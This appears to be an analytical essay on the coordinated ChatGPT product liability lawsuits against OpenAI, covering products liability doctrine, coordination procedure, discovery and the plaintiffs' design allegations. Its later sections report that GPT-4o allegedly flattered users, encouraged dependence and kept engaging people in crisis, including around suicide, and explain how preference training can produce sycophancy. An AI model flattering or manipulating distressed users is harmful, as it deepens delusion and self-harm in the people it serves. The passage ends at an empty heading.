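# The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases and the claim that they will rewrite AI products liability law

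## The argument that one case will rewrite the law

The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases are lawsuits in the Superior Court of California in San Francisco against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. The plaintiffs are ChatGPT users and relatives of users who died. They allege that the chatbot's design led people into delusion, self-harm and suicide. Much of their case rests on products liability, the law that requires makers and sellers to pay when a defective product injures someone. In *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 25 May 2026), the lawyer Harshita K. Ganesh makes a prediction about these suits in the subtitle, "The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability".

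Ganesh's article responds to a February 2026 order in which the Superior Court of California granted a request to coordinate twelve separate suits before one judge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Ganesh reads the order as a sign that lawsuits over harm from AI have grown from scattered individual complaints into large-scale products litigation, and compares them with the litigation over tobacco, silica, asbestos and opioids. Lawyers call such litigation a mass tort, meaning that many people bring similar claims over the same product or substance. Aaron Mak, a Politico journalist, made a similar comparison when he called an earlier ruling against another chatbot company AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", according to lecture slides from George Mason University (2026). The four precedents are not all alike, since much of the silica litigation collapsed after a federal judge found the medical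 diagnoses behind it unreliable.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It builds its answers from these predictions. Its developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so programmers don't write its replies in advance. The plaintiffs say this process gave ChatGPT a "sycophantic design", meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own good. They also say OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. Ganesh rightly emphasizes the word "sycophantic", because it turns a complaint about some terrible conversations into one about how OpenAI built the system, which is the kind of complaint products liability law covers.

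### Four unsettled questions

Ganesh lists four legal questions that have no settled answer and expects them to reach the appellate courts before the end of the decade.

One question is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Products liability law covers products, which courts have traditionally taken to mean tangible goods. The lawyers Berbari and Laws explain that courts have usually excluded software and apps by classing them as services or information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a boy who died by suicide after using the Character.AI chatbot, the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on specific features of its design. In its San Francisco filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. If a court accepts that description, Ganesh writes, it "will be dispositive", meaning it will decide the matter.

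The claim that one case will rewrite products liability law is too strong, because a plaintiff can lose the argument that something is a product and still win on negligence. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites a California trial court that held in October 2023 that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims to proceed. In March 2026, a jury found that social media companies were negligent in designing and operating their platforms and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm.

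Section 230, a 1996 US statute, protects online services from liability for information supplied by others. In the article's most confident forecast, Ganesh thinks it "highly unlikely" that this defence will succeed, because plaintiffs now target design features rather than content, an approach that has worked against social media companies.

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The question remains open, and Ganesh suggests that it may reach the US Supreme Court.

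The last question is whether courts can apply the usual design defect analysis to a language model. In that analysis, courts look for a flaw in the product's plan and often for a feasible alternative that would have avoided the injury. But a language model's answer does not trace back to a line of code that somebody wrote. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that an ordinary program does something because a human programmed it to, whereas nobody can say at a precise level why a generative system chooses one word over another.

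The quotation from Amodei comes from *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a post that the National Law Review published five days before it published Ganesh's article. The post contains the same four questions, in places in almost the same words, so it is better to count the two pieces as one statement of the problem than as two independent ones. The earlier post is more cautious. It notes that social media companies have used Section 230 successfully against claims over posted content, and it does not predict who will win. It adds that discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, may reveal which further safeguards were feasible. The comparison with tobacco, the claim about rewriting the law and the advice to companies are Ganesh's own.

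### The lessons for companies

Ganesh draws four lessons for AI companies and their lawyers. One is that the main dispute will be over discovery. Ganesh expects plaintiffs to ask for internal safety evaluations, model cards (documents in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks), records of red-teaming (exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and messages about product plans. Ganesh infers from the allegation of sycophantic design that the plaintiffs expect to find records showing that OpenAI knew of the problem and made deliberate trade-offs. Doug Austin, who covers electronic evidence for lawyers, gave this point the most room in eDiscovery Today's *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability*, and added a question mark to Ganesh's title.

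The February order gives little support to another supposed lesson, that companies can no longer win by arguing that they could not have known of the danger. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the order granted coordination, recommended San Francisco as the venue, and put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned. It decided nothing about what OpenAI knew, and a lawsuit filed after an injury cannot show what the maker knew before it. The order does put later defendants on notice, so a company that releases a flattering chatbot in 2027 will have trouble calling the risk unforeseeable.

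Ganesh also tells companies that the dispute over "product" versus "service" will set the direction of the litigation, and that spending on safety is now part of preparing for a lawsuit as well as a matter of ethics. Ganesh says a company with documented, repeated safety testing will be in a better position than one without, and that "a paper trail will make or break a company". This advice conflicts with the lesson about discovery, because the records that show a company tested carefully also show which dangers it found and when. If the company found a danger and shipped the product anyway, those records give the plaintiff strong evidence.

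These are lessons for defendants, and Ganesh seems to write from their perspective. The podcast episode *Upselling*, about a junior lawyer's view of AI in law firms, introduces Ganesh and links to CMBG3 Law, a Boston firm that the link describes with the word "Defense". The National Law Review's *CMBG3 Law* lists the firm's clients as "corporations, insurers and individuals" in fields including products liability and mass torts. According to Assent's *John Gardella*, one of the firm's owners represents many companies in litigation over PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Lawyers who advise companies have some reason to describe a legal threat as large. But they also judge such threats for a living, and a defence lawyer gains nothing in court by conceding that Section 230 will probably fail.

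Events since May have supported the article's claim about the volume of lawsuits. Ganesh had already cited a separate California suit over a murder-suicide and a federal complaint over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The federal complaint has eight counts, including negligent entrustment, a claim usually made against someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight shared the same counsel and large passages of text, and that five private complaints arrived at about the same time. However, more lawsuits do not make new law, and understanding what would requires some knowledge of existing law.

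### Negligence, strict liability and the lathe

An injured person who sues the maker of a product usually has two routes. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Negligence concerns conduct and applies whether or not a product is involved. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the plaintiff shows both, the maker is liable even if it took reasonable care.

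California created the modern form of this rule in a case about a power tool. William Greenman owned a Shopsmith, which worked as a saw, drill and wood lathe. In 1957 a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and struck him on the forehead. Experts testified that the machine's set screws were inadequate, so normal vibration let its parts shift and release the wood. A jury awarded $65,000 against the manufacturer, which appealed, arguing in part that Greenman had waited too long to notify it of the breach of warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that this notice rule, borrowed from the law of sales contracts, did not bar his claim. It ruled that a manufacturer that puts a product on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that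 manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people who suffer them cannot protect themselves. Other states soon adopted similar rules.

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect, and the same machine can illustrate them all:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan. Suppose the drawings call for sound steel screws and one lathe leaves the factory with a cracked one. That lathe is defective and its neighbours on the shelf are fine.
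- A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, shared by every unit. If the drawings call for screws too weak to hold against normal vibration, every lathe is defective, including the ones that have not yet hurt anybody. This was the heart of Greenman's evidence.
- A warning defect, or failure to warn, can exist in a machine that is soundly planned and soundly built. If the lathe may throw pieces of wood above a certain size and the manual is silent about it, the maker has sold it without an adequate warning.

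Everyday cases follow the same pattern. Chambers, which publishes lawyer rankings, explains product liability with the examples of faulty brakes, contaminated food and medicine without a proper warning on its label.

The suits against OpenAI are mostly about ChatGPT's design and warnings. None alleges that a user received a badly made copy, but strict liability is strictest for such manufacturing defects, where a court only has to compare the unit with its intended design. For warnings, California asks whether the maker knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. "Liability without fault" therefore overstates what the plaintiffs would gain if courts classed ChatGPT as a product.

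Plaintiffs would still benefit if ChatGPT counted as a product, because they could focus a design claim on the product itself and spend less effort proving that OpenAI's staff behaved unreasonably. Supporters of strict liability apply Traynor's argument to AI. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies that seek the revenue. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* argues that if AI agents sometimes harm outsiders even when people use them with all reasonable care, negligence law may leave those outsiders without compensation.

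### From complaint to appeal

A civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. In California the defendant can reply with a demurrer, an argument that the complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true. Greenman's opponent, for example, might have argued that the law gave no claim to someone who complained so late. If the judge accepts a demurrer, the case can end there. Otherwise it continues, and the plaintiff still has to prove the allegations. The ruling in *Garcia* came at the equivalent stage in a federal court, so when Ganesh writes that the court "determined that the chatbot was a product", the determination rested on facts that the judge had to assume.

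Discovery comes next, after which a defendant may ask the judge to end the case without a trial by arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a large group of similar cases, the judge may arrange a test trial of one to estimate what the others are worth. The losing side can then appeal. Appellate judges review whether the trial court applied the law correctly, without hearing the witnesses again. The parties can settle the case at any of these stages.

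Normally, only an appeal produces precedent, a decision that other courts must follow. The jury's verdict gave Greenman $65,000 but changed nothing for anyone else. The rule came from the state's highest court, which heard the case because the manufacturer appealed. If the company had paid instead, the rule would have come from a different case.

### Three meanings of "rewriting the law"

Most people who hear that one case will rewrite the law would picture a case like *Greenman*, which set a new rule that bound other courts. For the ChatGPT cases to do the same, an appellate court would have to issue a binding opinion that changes what a plaintiff must prove, for instance by holding that conversational software is a product. A jury verdict of any size would not be enough, because it does not bind other courts.

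"Rewriting" might also mean that courts apply an old rule to a new thing. If judges allowed claims against chatbots to proceed under the tests they use for lathes, the tests would stay the same, but companies that never expected to face them would have to meet them. *AI Product Liability* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes the present trend in these terms, with AI litigation gathering around "a familiar body of doctrine". The evidence for such a change would be a series of rulings in several courts, none of which would need to bind the next.

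Finally, companies may change what they do without any ruling, because they fear a verdict or want insurance. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) write for such companies in the Chambers guide *Product Liability and Safety*. They concede that courts have not definitively classed AI as a product. But they say jurors deciding whether a harm was foreseeable and a design reasonable will reason as they would about a product, whatever the company's terms of service call it. They therefore advise companies to consider how their design decisions will look years later. Evidence of this kind of change would include altered products, new safety tests and settlements, along with some reason to credit the lawsuits for them, since bad publicity, new statutes and a company's own research can produce the same changes.

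Ganesh's subtitle would be accurate only if the cases produced a new binding rule, but the article itself is more modest. Ganesh expects the answer to whether AI is a product or a service to "vary by jurisdiction" and the argument to last for years. That would mean many courts applying old rules at different speeds. Companies can also follow the article's four lessons now, while the San Francisco cases are still undecided.

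## How the lawsuits were joined and what discovery can reach

On 14 November 2025, three law firms asked California's court authorities to put eight lawsuits against OpenAI before one judge. The firms had filed seven of them eight days earlier in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Matthew and Maria Raine had filed the eighth in August over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In their petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the firms argued that the cases were nearly identical. In all eight, the plaintiffs blamed the same model, GPT-4o, for deaths or injuries from April 2025 onwards, and the main defendants were several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman.

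The firms estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would require lawyers to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other people under oath, in depositions. They said OpenAI would also have to retrieve terabytes of electronic records. If the cases proceeded separately, they said, several judges would hear the same arguments and might rule on them differently. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, republished the petition in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and warned readers that it was a "partisan presentation". The people in the suits differed more than the petition suggests. Five suits concerned users who had died, aged from 16 to 48, and in the other three, living users sued over delusions and other psychological harm.

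Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it. By then the court had received notice of four more suits, bringing the total to twelve. His written order of 3 February lists five cases from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from Alameda and San Diego. Press counts vary from an initial 10 in Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) to 13 in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The thirteenth was probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the petitioners had listed on a spreadsheet. Murphy saw no sign that they had given proper notice of it, so he left it for the next judge.

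While the cases were on hold, nobody could file a motion about discovery or challenge a complaint, but lawyers who had already exchanged discovery requests still had to negotiate over the answers in good faith. Murphy also cancelled a 19 February hearing at which OpenAI would have asked for its own pause. The petitioners had headed their papers "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". The court titled the proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that title does not affect whether ChatGPT is a product.

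### Why OpenAI agreed and two plaintiffs objected

OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition. The Raines and First County Bank opposed the petition. The bank is the executor for Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Murphy's order does not state either side's reasons, and the opponents' reasons have not appeared elsewhere.

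OpenAI's reasons are easier to guess, because it made a similar argument in another court a few weeks later. Soelberg's own estate had sued in federal court, and in March 2026 OpenAI asked the judge there to dismiss or pause that suit. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026), the company said the suit threatened to waste court resources and produce piecemeal litigation that duplicated the state proceeding. Having a single judge also means a defendant has to win the same argument fewer times. When a federal panel gathered the copyright suits against OpenAI before one judge in 2025, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025) called it a tactical win that left plaintiffs with fewer attempts. The article also noted a risk for OpenAI, because the judge had already ruled against it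 on key questions.

The Raines probably had the most to lose from a delay, because their suit was the first and had moved ahead of the others. The petitioners wrote in mid-November that OpenAI had not yet answered any complaint, but it had responded to the Raines' by 25 November, according to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The Raines' law firm, Edelson, was not among the petitioning firms, so joining the cases could give other lawyers some control over the Raines' case. First County Bank could object that its case was different in kind, since most of the other suits concern harm users did to themselves.

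### The test for coordination

Coordination is California's procedure for complex cases that share a question of law or fact but are pending in different counties. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 404*, the request goes to the chairperson of the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. A court's presiding judge can make the request, as can any party with that judge's permission. All the plaintiffs or all the defendants in any one suit can also apply directly, which avoids "delay and duplication of effort", according to California Courts' *Civil Case Coordination*. The chairperson may then assign a judge to decide whether coordination is appropriate. In this case, that judge was Murphy.

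The petitioner has to show that the cases are complex, meaning they need exceptional management by a judge. Mass torts are provisionally complex under California's court rules. The petitioner must also show, under California's Code of Civil Procedure section 404.1, that having one judge hear all the cases for all purposes would "promote the ends of justice." The judge considers whether the common questions predominate, how convenient the arrangement is for parties, witnesses and lawyers, and how far each case has developed. The judge also considers the efficient use of the courts, their calendars, the danger of duplicate or conflicting rulings, and the likelihood that the cases would settle if they stayed separate.

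California's appellate courts have read this test generously. The petitioners relied heavily on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), which involved about 600 breast implant cases. A trial judge had refused coordination because the cases involved different implants, manufacturers, warnings and injuries. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning because the lawyers could prepare the cases more efficiently together and the coordinating judge could separate any unusual ones. The ChatGPT petition was easier to grant because it involved one main defendant and one model.

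The factor that most favoured the Raines was how far each case had developed. The petitioners' argument that every case was at an early stage was weaker by the January hearing than it had been in November. But the Raines' lead of a few months was small for litigation of this size, and Murphy evidently did not think it outweighed the benefits of having a single judge.

### What stays separate

The lawsuits were coordinated, so they remain separate suits under one judge. Each family keeps its own complaint and claim for damages, and the cases need not go to trial together or even in the same place, as the court in *McGhan* noted. Many people, including Ganesh and OpenAI, call the proceeding a consolidation, but in the strict sense, full consolidation merges several suits into one, usually with a single judgment.

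In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result generally binds even members who never came to court. This works best when the members' injuries are alike. One of the October 2026 lawsuits that Bernard and Hendrix describe is a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. Suicide claims are poorly suited to class actions because whether ChatGPT contributed to a death depends on the history of the person who died.

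The nearest federal equivalent of coordination is multidistrict litigation. A panel of judges moves related federal cases from around the country to one judge, who handles them up to trial. Any cases still open then normally return to their original courts, whereas a coordinating judge in California can keep cases for trial. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2025) noted in its order on the copyright suits that the chosen judge can set up separate tracks for different claims. A coordinating judge in California has similar freedom, which would partly meet First County Bank's likely objection.

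Neither the federal panel nor California's Judicial Council can take cases from the other's court system, so the two suits over the deaths of Soelberg and Adams are proceeding separately. OpenAI had asked the federal court to defer to the state proceeding under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows this in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. A failure-to-warn claim depends on the risk that OpenAI knew or should have known about. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide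 tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg thought this risk might differ between the two deaths. The state and federal judges, who sit in the same city, may now reach different conclusions about the same user's conversations with ChatGPT.

Claims over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have also gone to federal court. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reported that seven victims' families sued in federal court in April, and The Guardian (2026) reported 30 more suits in September over the shooting. Florida's government sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. Including these suits, Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts set to consider many of the same claims. Coordination reduces the chance of conflicting rulings among California's trial courts, but it does not extend to these other cases.

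### The proceeding since February

OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they would file a number of new cases, which it expected to join the existing ones. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco court has since taken over the proceeding. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) added in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

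In early August, Schulman approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. In such litigation, lead counsel normally argue the shared motions and question the defendant's witnesses for everyone, while each plaintiff's own lawyer handles the issues specific to that plaintiff. Schulman warned that he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate. The warning may have been more than a formality, since two plaintiffs had opposed joining the cases at all.

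Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is now also a defendant. That may complicate discovery, because Microsoft has its own records and lawyers and may not want to defend every decision OpenAI made.

On 14 October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco, all of which the group expects to join the proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of them together, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father described the conversations with ChatGPT that the family blames. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated lawsuits at 33 on 1 December, almost three times the number in Murphy's order but well short of the 50 that lawyers forecast in July.

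The newer cases also weaken the petitioners' original argument that all the suits concerned one version of one product. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* still described the coordinated suits as arising from GPT-4o. But Habib died in April 2026, a year after the start of the period covered by the first eight suits, and OpenAI changes ChatGPT often. Schulman may have to decide whether evidence about the spring 2025 model reveals much about the one Habib used.

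No demurrer ruling or trial date had been reported by early December 2026. Coverage of the proceeding also mentions no discovery order and no master complaint, a single document setting out the allegations all the plaintiffs share. The latest reported court order approved the leadership team. More than a year after the Raines sued, the case that Ganesh expects to rewrite the law has produced no known ruling on any of Ganesh's four questions.

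### What the plaintiffs can ask for

Ganesh expects the main dispute to be over discovery. California's rules let plaintiffs request any unprivileged material relevant to the subject of the case if it would be admissible at trial or seems reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. Plaintiffs can demand documents, send written questions and take depositions. The judge can refuse a request whose burden clearly outweighs its likely value.

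The most obvious target of discovery is OpenAI's safety testing. Evaluations might show how often GPT-4o agreed with a delusional user or continued a conversation about suicide. Red-team records could show what testers got it to do. Both could show what OpenAI knew of the danger, which would help with the claims for failure to warn and negligence.

The plaintiffs will also want to know how OpenAI decided to release the model. In the federal case, Soelberg's estate alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" internal safety procedures before launching GPT-4o. Launch schedules, messages between managers and objections from staff could support or undermine that allegation. If engineers had built a safer version or tested an extra safeguard, the records might show what it cost and why the company left it out. OpenAI's own working prototype would be among the strongest evidence for a plaintiff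 who has to prove that a better design was feasible. Altman may try to avoid a deposition, since California courts sometimes protect senior executives who know little about the facts, but he would find that harder to argue because he is a named defendant.

Discovery can also reach the conversations themselves. ChatGPT's records can preserve every word the user and the chatbot wrote, whereas Greenman needed experts to reconstruct what had happened inside his lathe. Both sides can use these records. OpenAI has objected that the Raines' original complaint quoted selected portions of Adam's chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts.

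Chat logs show what ChatGPT wrote but not why, and internal documents may not explain that either. The plaintiffs' experts may therefore ask to test the version their clients used, for example by giving it the same messages many times with and without a proposed safeguard. That would require OpenAI to have kept the old model and the settings it ran with. OpenAI would probably also resist such a request more than a request for emails, because the model is its most valuable secret.

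Both sides can use discovery, so OpenAI can request medical records, school records and messages to friends to look for other explanations of a death. The company has said that it will seek only information relevant to the case and the specific allegations, and that its response to the Raines contains "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Some families with strong claims may prefer to settle rather than let OpenAI's lawyers search their child's phone.

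### Privilege, trade secrets and privacy

The firmest limit on discovery is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. California judges cannot override it merely because the other side needs the document. But the privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a test result does not become privileged because an engineer copied it to the legal department. An OpenAI lawyer's memo on whether that result exposed the company to lawsuits would be protected.

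This leaves room for argument about safety reviews that lawyers supervised. A company might say that a review's main purpose was legal advice, while plaintiffs would reply that engineers needed it to build the product anyway. A company generally cannot rely on a review to prove that it was careful while withholding it from the plaintiffs. Ganesh's advice to keep a paper trail therefore works only for documents that the company is willing to disclose.

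Trade secrets have weaker protection. In California the owner of a trade secret may refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would conceal a fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tyre failure wanted the maker's rubber formulas. The Court of Appeal held that they first had to show why they needed the formulas to prove their case, and that their expert had not done so. Plaintiffs who want ChatGPT's internal workings may face the same demand. They would do better to explain which test they want to run and what it could prove than to ask for everything about how OpenAI trained the model. If a judge orders disclosure, a protective order can limit it to the lawyers and experts in the case.

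User privacy is less of an obstacle when the user or the user's family is suing. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's transcripts to the court under seal, and by December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of them sealed. Other people's conversations are harder to get, because those people have not put their mental health at issue in a lawsuit and may not know that anyone wants to read their messages. Such conversations can still be obtained in some cases. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that San Francisco Judge Harold Kahn told OpenAI to provide copies of the man's chats. That request concerned one man and an alleged danger to one woman, so a request for thousands of strangers' chats would need a different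 justification.

### The 20 million logs

The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in the federal cases described above, have already fought the company over a request of that kind. They wanted to see what ChatGPT had been writing for its users. The dispute began in 2025, when a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial questions for the main judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that users wished to delete. In May the company told the court that the order was an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025).

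By November the dispute had moved from keeping the logs to handing them over. The court had ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million anonymized consumer conversations, and OpenAI had asked it to reconsider. In a letter of 12 November, Maisel (2025), a lawyer for the news publishers, urged the court to hold OpenAI to its original deadline of 14 November. The publishers were to view the logs remotely in a secure environment, and OpenAI expected to finish removing identifying details by the end of the month. According to the Raines' law firm, Edelson (2026), Judge Sidney Stein ordered OpenAI to produce the sample in January 2026.

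The privacy objection delayed the disclosure and affected its form, but did not prevent it. The sample is also small relative to the service, which had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Stein's order does not bind a California state judge, but Schulman could adopt the same method of sampling, removing names and restricting access. The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI has done it before.

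A similar sample would suit the San Francisco cases less well. The publishers are looking for copied text, which is visible in the log whoever the user was. The San Francisco plaintiffs want to know how ChatGPT behaved with people in distress. A large sample could help them show that its flattery was a general feature of the design and not an accident in a few conversations, but it could not easily show what happened to those people afterwards. Someone describing a breakdown may also mention a town, an employer or a child's illness, so removing the name may not hide who they are. Schulman might reasonably allow a smaller and more carefully screened sample than Stein did.

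### How much depends on discovery

The copyright dispute went on for months over a single category of records, which supports Ganesh's prediction. The San Francisco plaintiffs want several categories from at least two large companies. But the petitioners told the court that their cases would be "heavily dependent on motion practice", meaning written requests for the judge to rule on a point. They expected each case to begin with a demurrer, probably with First Amendment arguments, and thought the two sides would almost inevitably challenge each other's experts later. They also expected OpenAI to ask the judge after discovery to end the cases without a trial.

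Discovery matters less to three of Ganesh's four questions than the article implies, because the judge can decide a demurrer without internal documents. Whether ChatGPT is a product, whether Section 230 applies and whether ChatGPT's output is protected speech are largely legal questions, although evidence about how the system works could affect the answers. The fourth question, how to judge a language model's design, depends far more on discovery because the plaintiffs may need OpenAI's records to show that a safer design was possible.

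If Schulman ruled early that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims might fail, but the plaintiffs could still seek most of the same records for their negligence claims. A First Amendment ruling broad enough to bar every claim would end both the cases and discovery. The dispute over documents is therefore likely to be long, but the plaintiffs may first have to win some of the arguments that Ganesh lists as separate questions.

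Discovery may have its largest effect on settlement, because claims settle for more when the records are more damaging. If the cases settle, the public may never see those records, because protective orders often keep documents confidential unless someone uses them in open court. Lawyers in the federal cases and the state attorneys general can still request the same material in their own courts.

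## What the plaintiffs say is wrong with ChatGPT's design

In their petition to join the lawsuits, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs' lawyers name five features of GPT-4o: a persistent memory, "anthropomorphic mannerisms", heightened sycophancy, an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement" and 24-hour availability. They say OpenAI designed these features to make users psychologically dependent on ChatGPT. They also allege that ChatGPT failed to stop or escalate conversations with people in crisis. The individual complaints add that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety testing, and a *Complaint* (2026) filed in April alleges that the company designed the model "to never say no".

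### What the features do

ChatGPT's memory feature stores notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. OpenAI turned it on by default and described it as a convenience. The plaintiffs say it also gave ChatGPT a record of people's weak points. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for a Wisconsin man named Jacob Irwin, quotes one note that records his weight loss, his low mood after a breakup and his supposed invention of a faster-than-light drive. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT then mixed praise for his physics with encouragement about his body and his love life. The complaint wrongly defines "memory" as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which researchers call memorization and which is unrelated to the stored notes.

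ChatGPT's human-like manner consists of phrases such as "I'm here for you", expressions of sympathy and a consistent tone from one conversation to the next. The plaintiffs say that users, especially teenagers, come to take these for real care. Almost any program that writes ordinary English will sometimes use the word "I", so the plaintiffs will probably need to challenge something narrower, such as declarations of friendship or love.

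ChatGPT also tends to end its answers with a question or an offer to continue. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege that it did this even after he mentioned suicide, with lines such as "I'm here if you want to talk more". They call this a choice to favour long sessions over safety. The messages alone cannot prove that motive, because a crisis-line volunteer might say the same thing for good reasons. Records of what OpenAI rewarded in training would be better evidence. Altman denied the motive in an October 2025 post, writing that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wants it to, and "not because we are usage-maxxing".

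Constant availability is the weakest of the five complaints on its own, since websites are available at all hours, but it matters more in combination with the others. A friend listening to a wild theory would eventually stop to sleep, but Irwin sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in 48 hours and, his lawyers say, it answered every one.

The plaintiffs say sycophancy makes ChatGPT's other design features dangerous. Without it, a chatbot that remembered everything, sounded kind and was always available could still tell users they were mistaken.

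### How training can produce flattery

Developers can end up with a sycophantic model without anyone deciding to build one. They start with a model that predicts text and have it write two answers to the same prompt. A person chooses the better answer. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two scores:

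P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60 times out of 100. Under the formula, the flattering answer scores about 0.4 higher, and the adjustment then favours the higher-scoring answer. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, a model that began by giving the two answers equally often will end up giving the flattering one about 98 times in 100. The numbers are only an illustration, but training can in this way lead a model to almost always give the kind of answer that raters only mildly prefer.

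Raters have that mild preference because they judge an answer just after reading it, often without knowing whether it is correct, and never see what the advice does to somebody over three months. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues examined the kind of data developers use for this training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

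The plaintiffs say OpenAI "engineered" GPT-4o to flatter, but this explanation suggests that the flattery was a by-product of a decision to train on approval. The difference may not matter much for strict liability, since a maker can be liable for a defect it never intended. It matters more for the punitive damages that some plaintiffs want, because California reserves those for malice, oppression or fraud.

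### The update OpenAI withdrew

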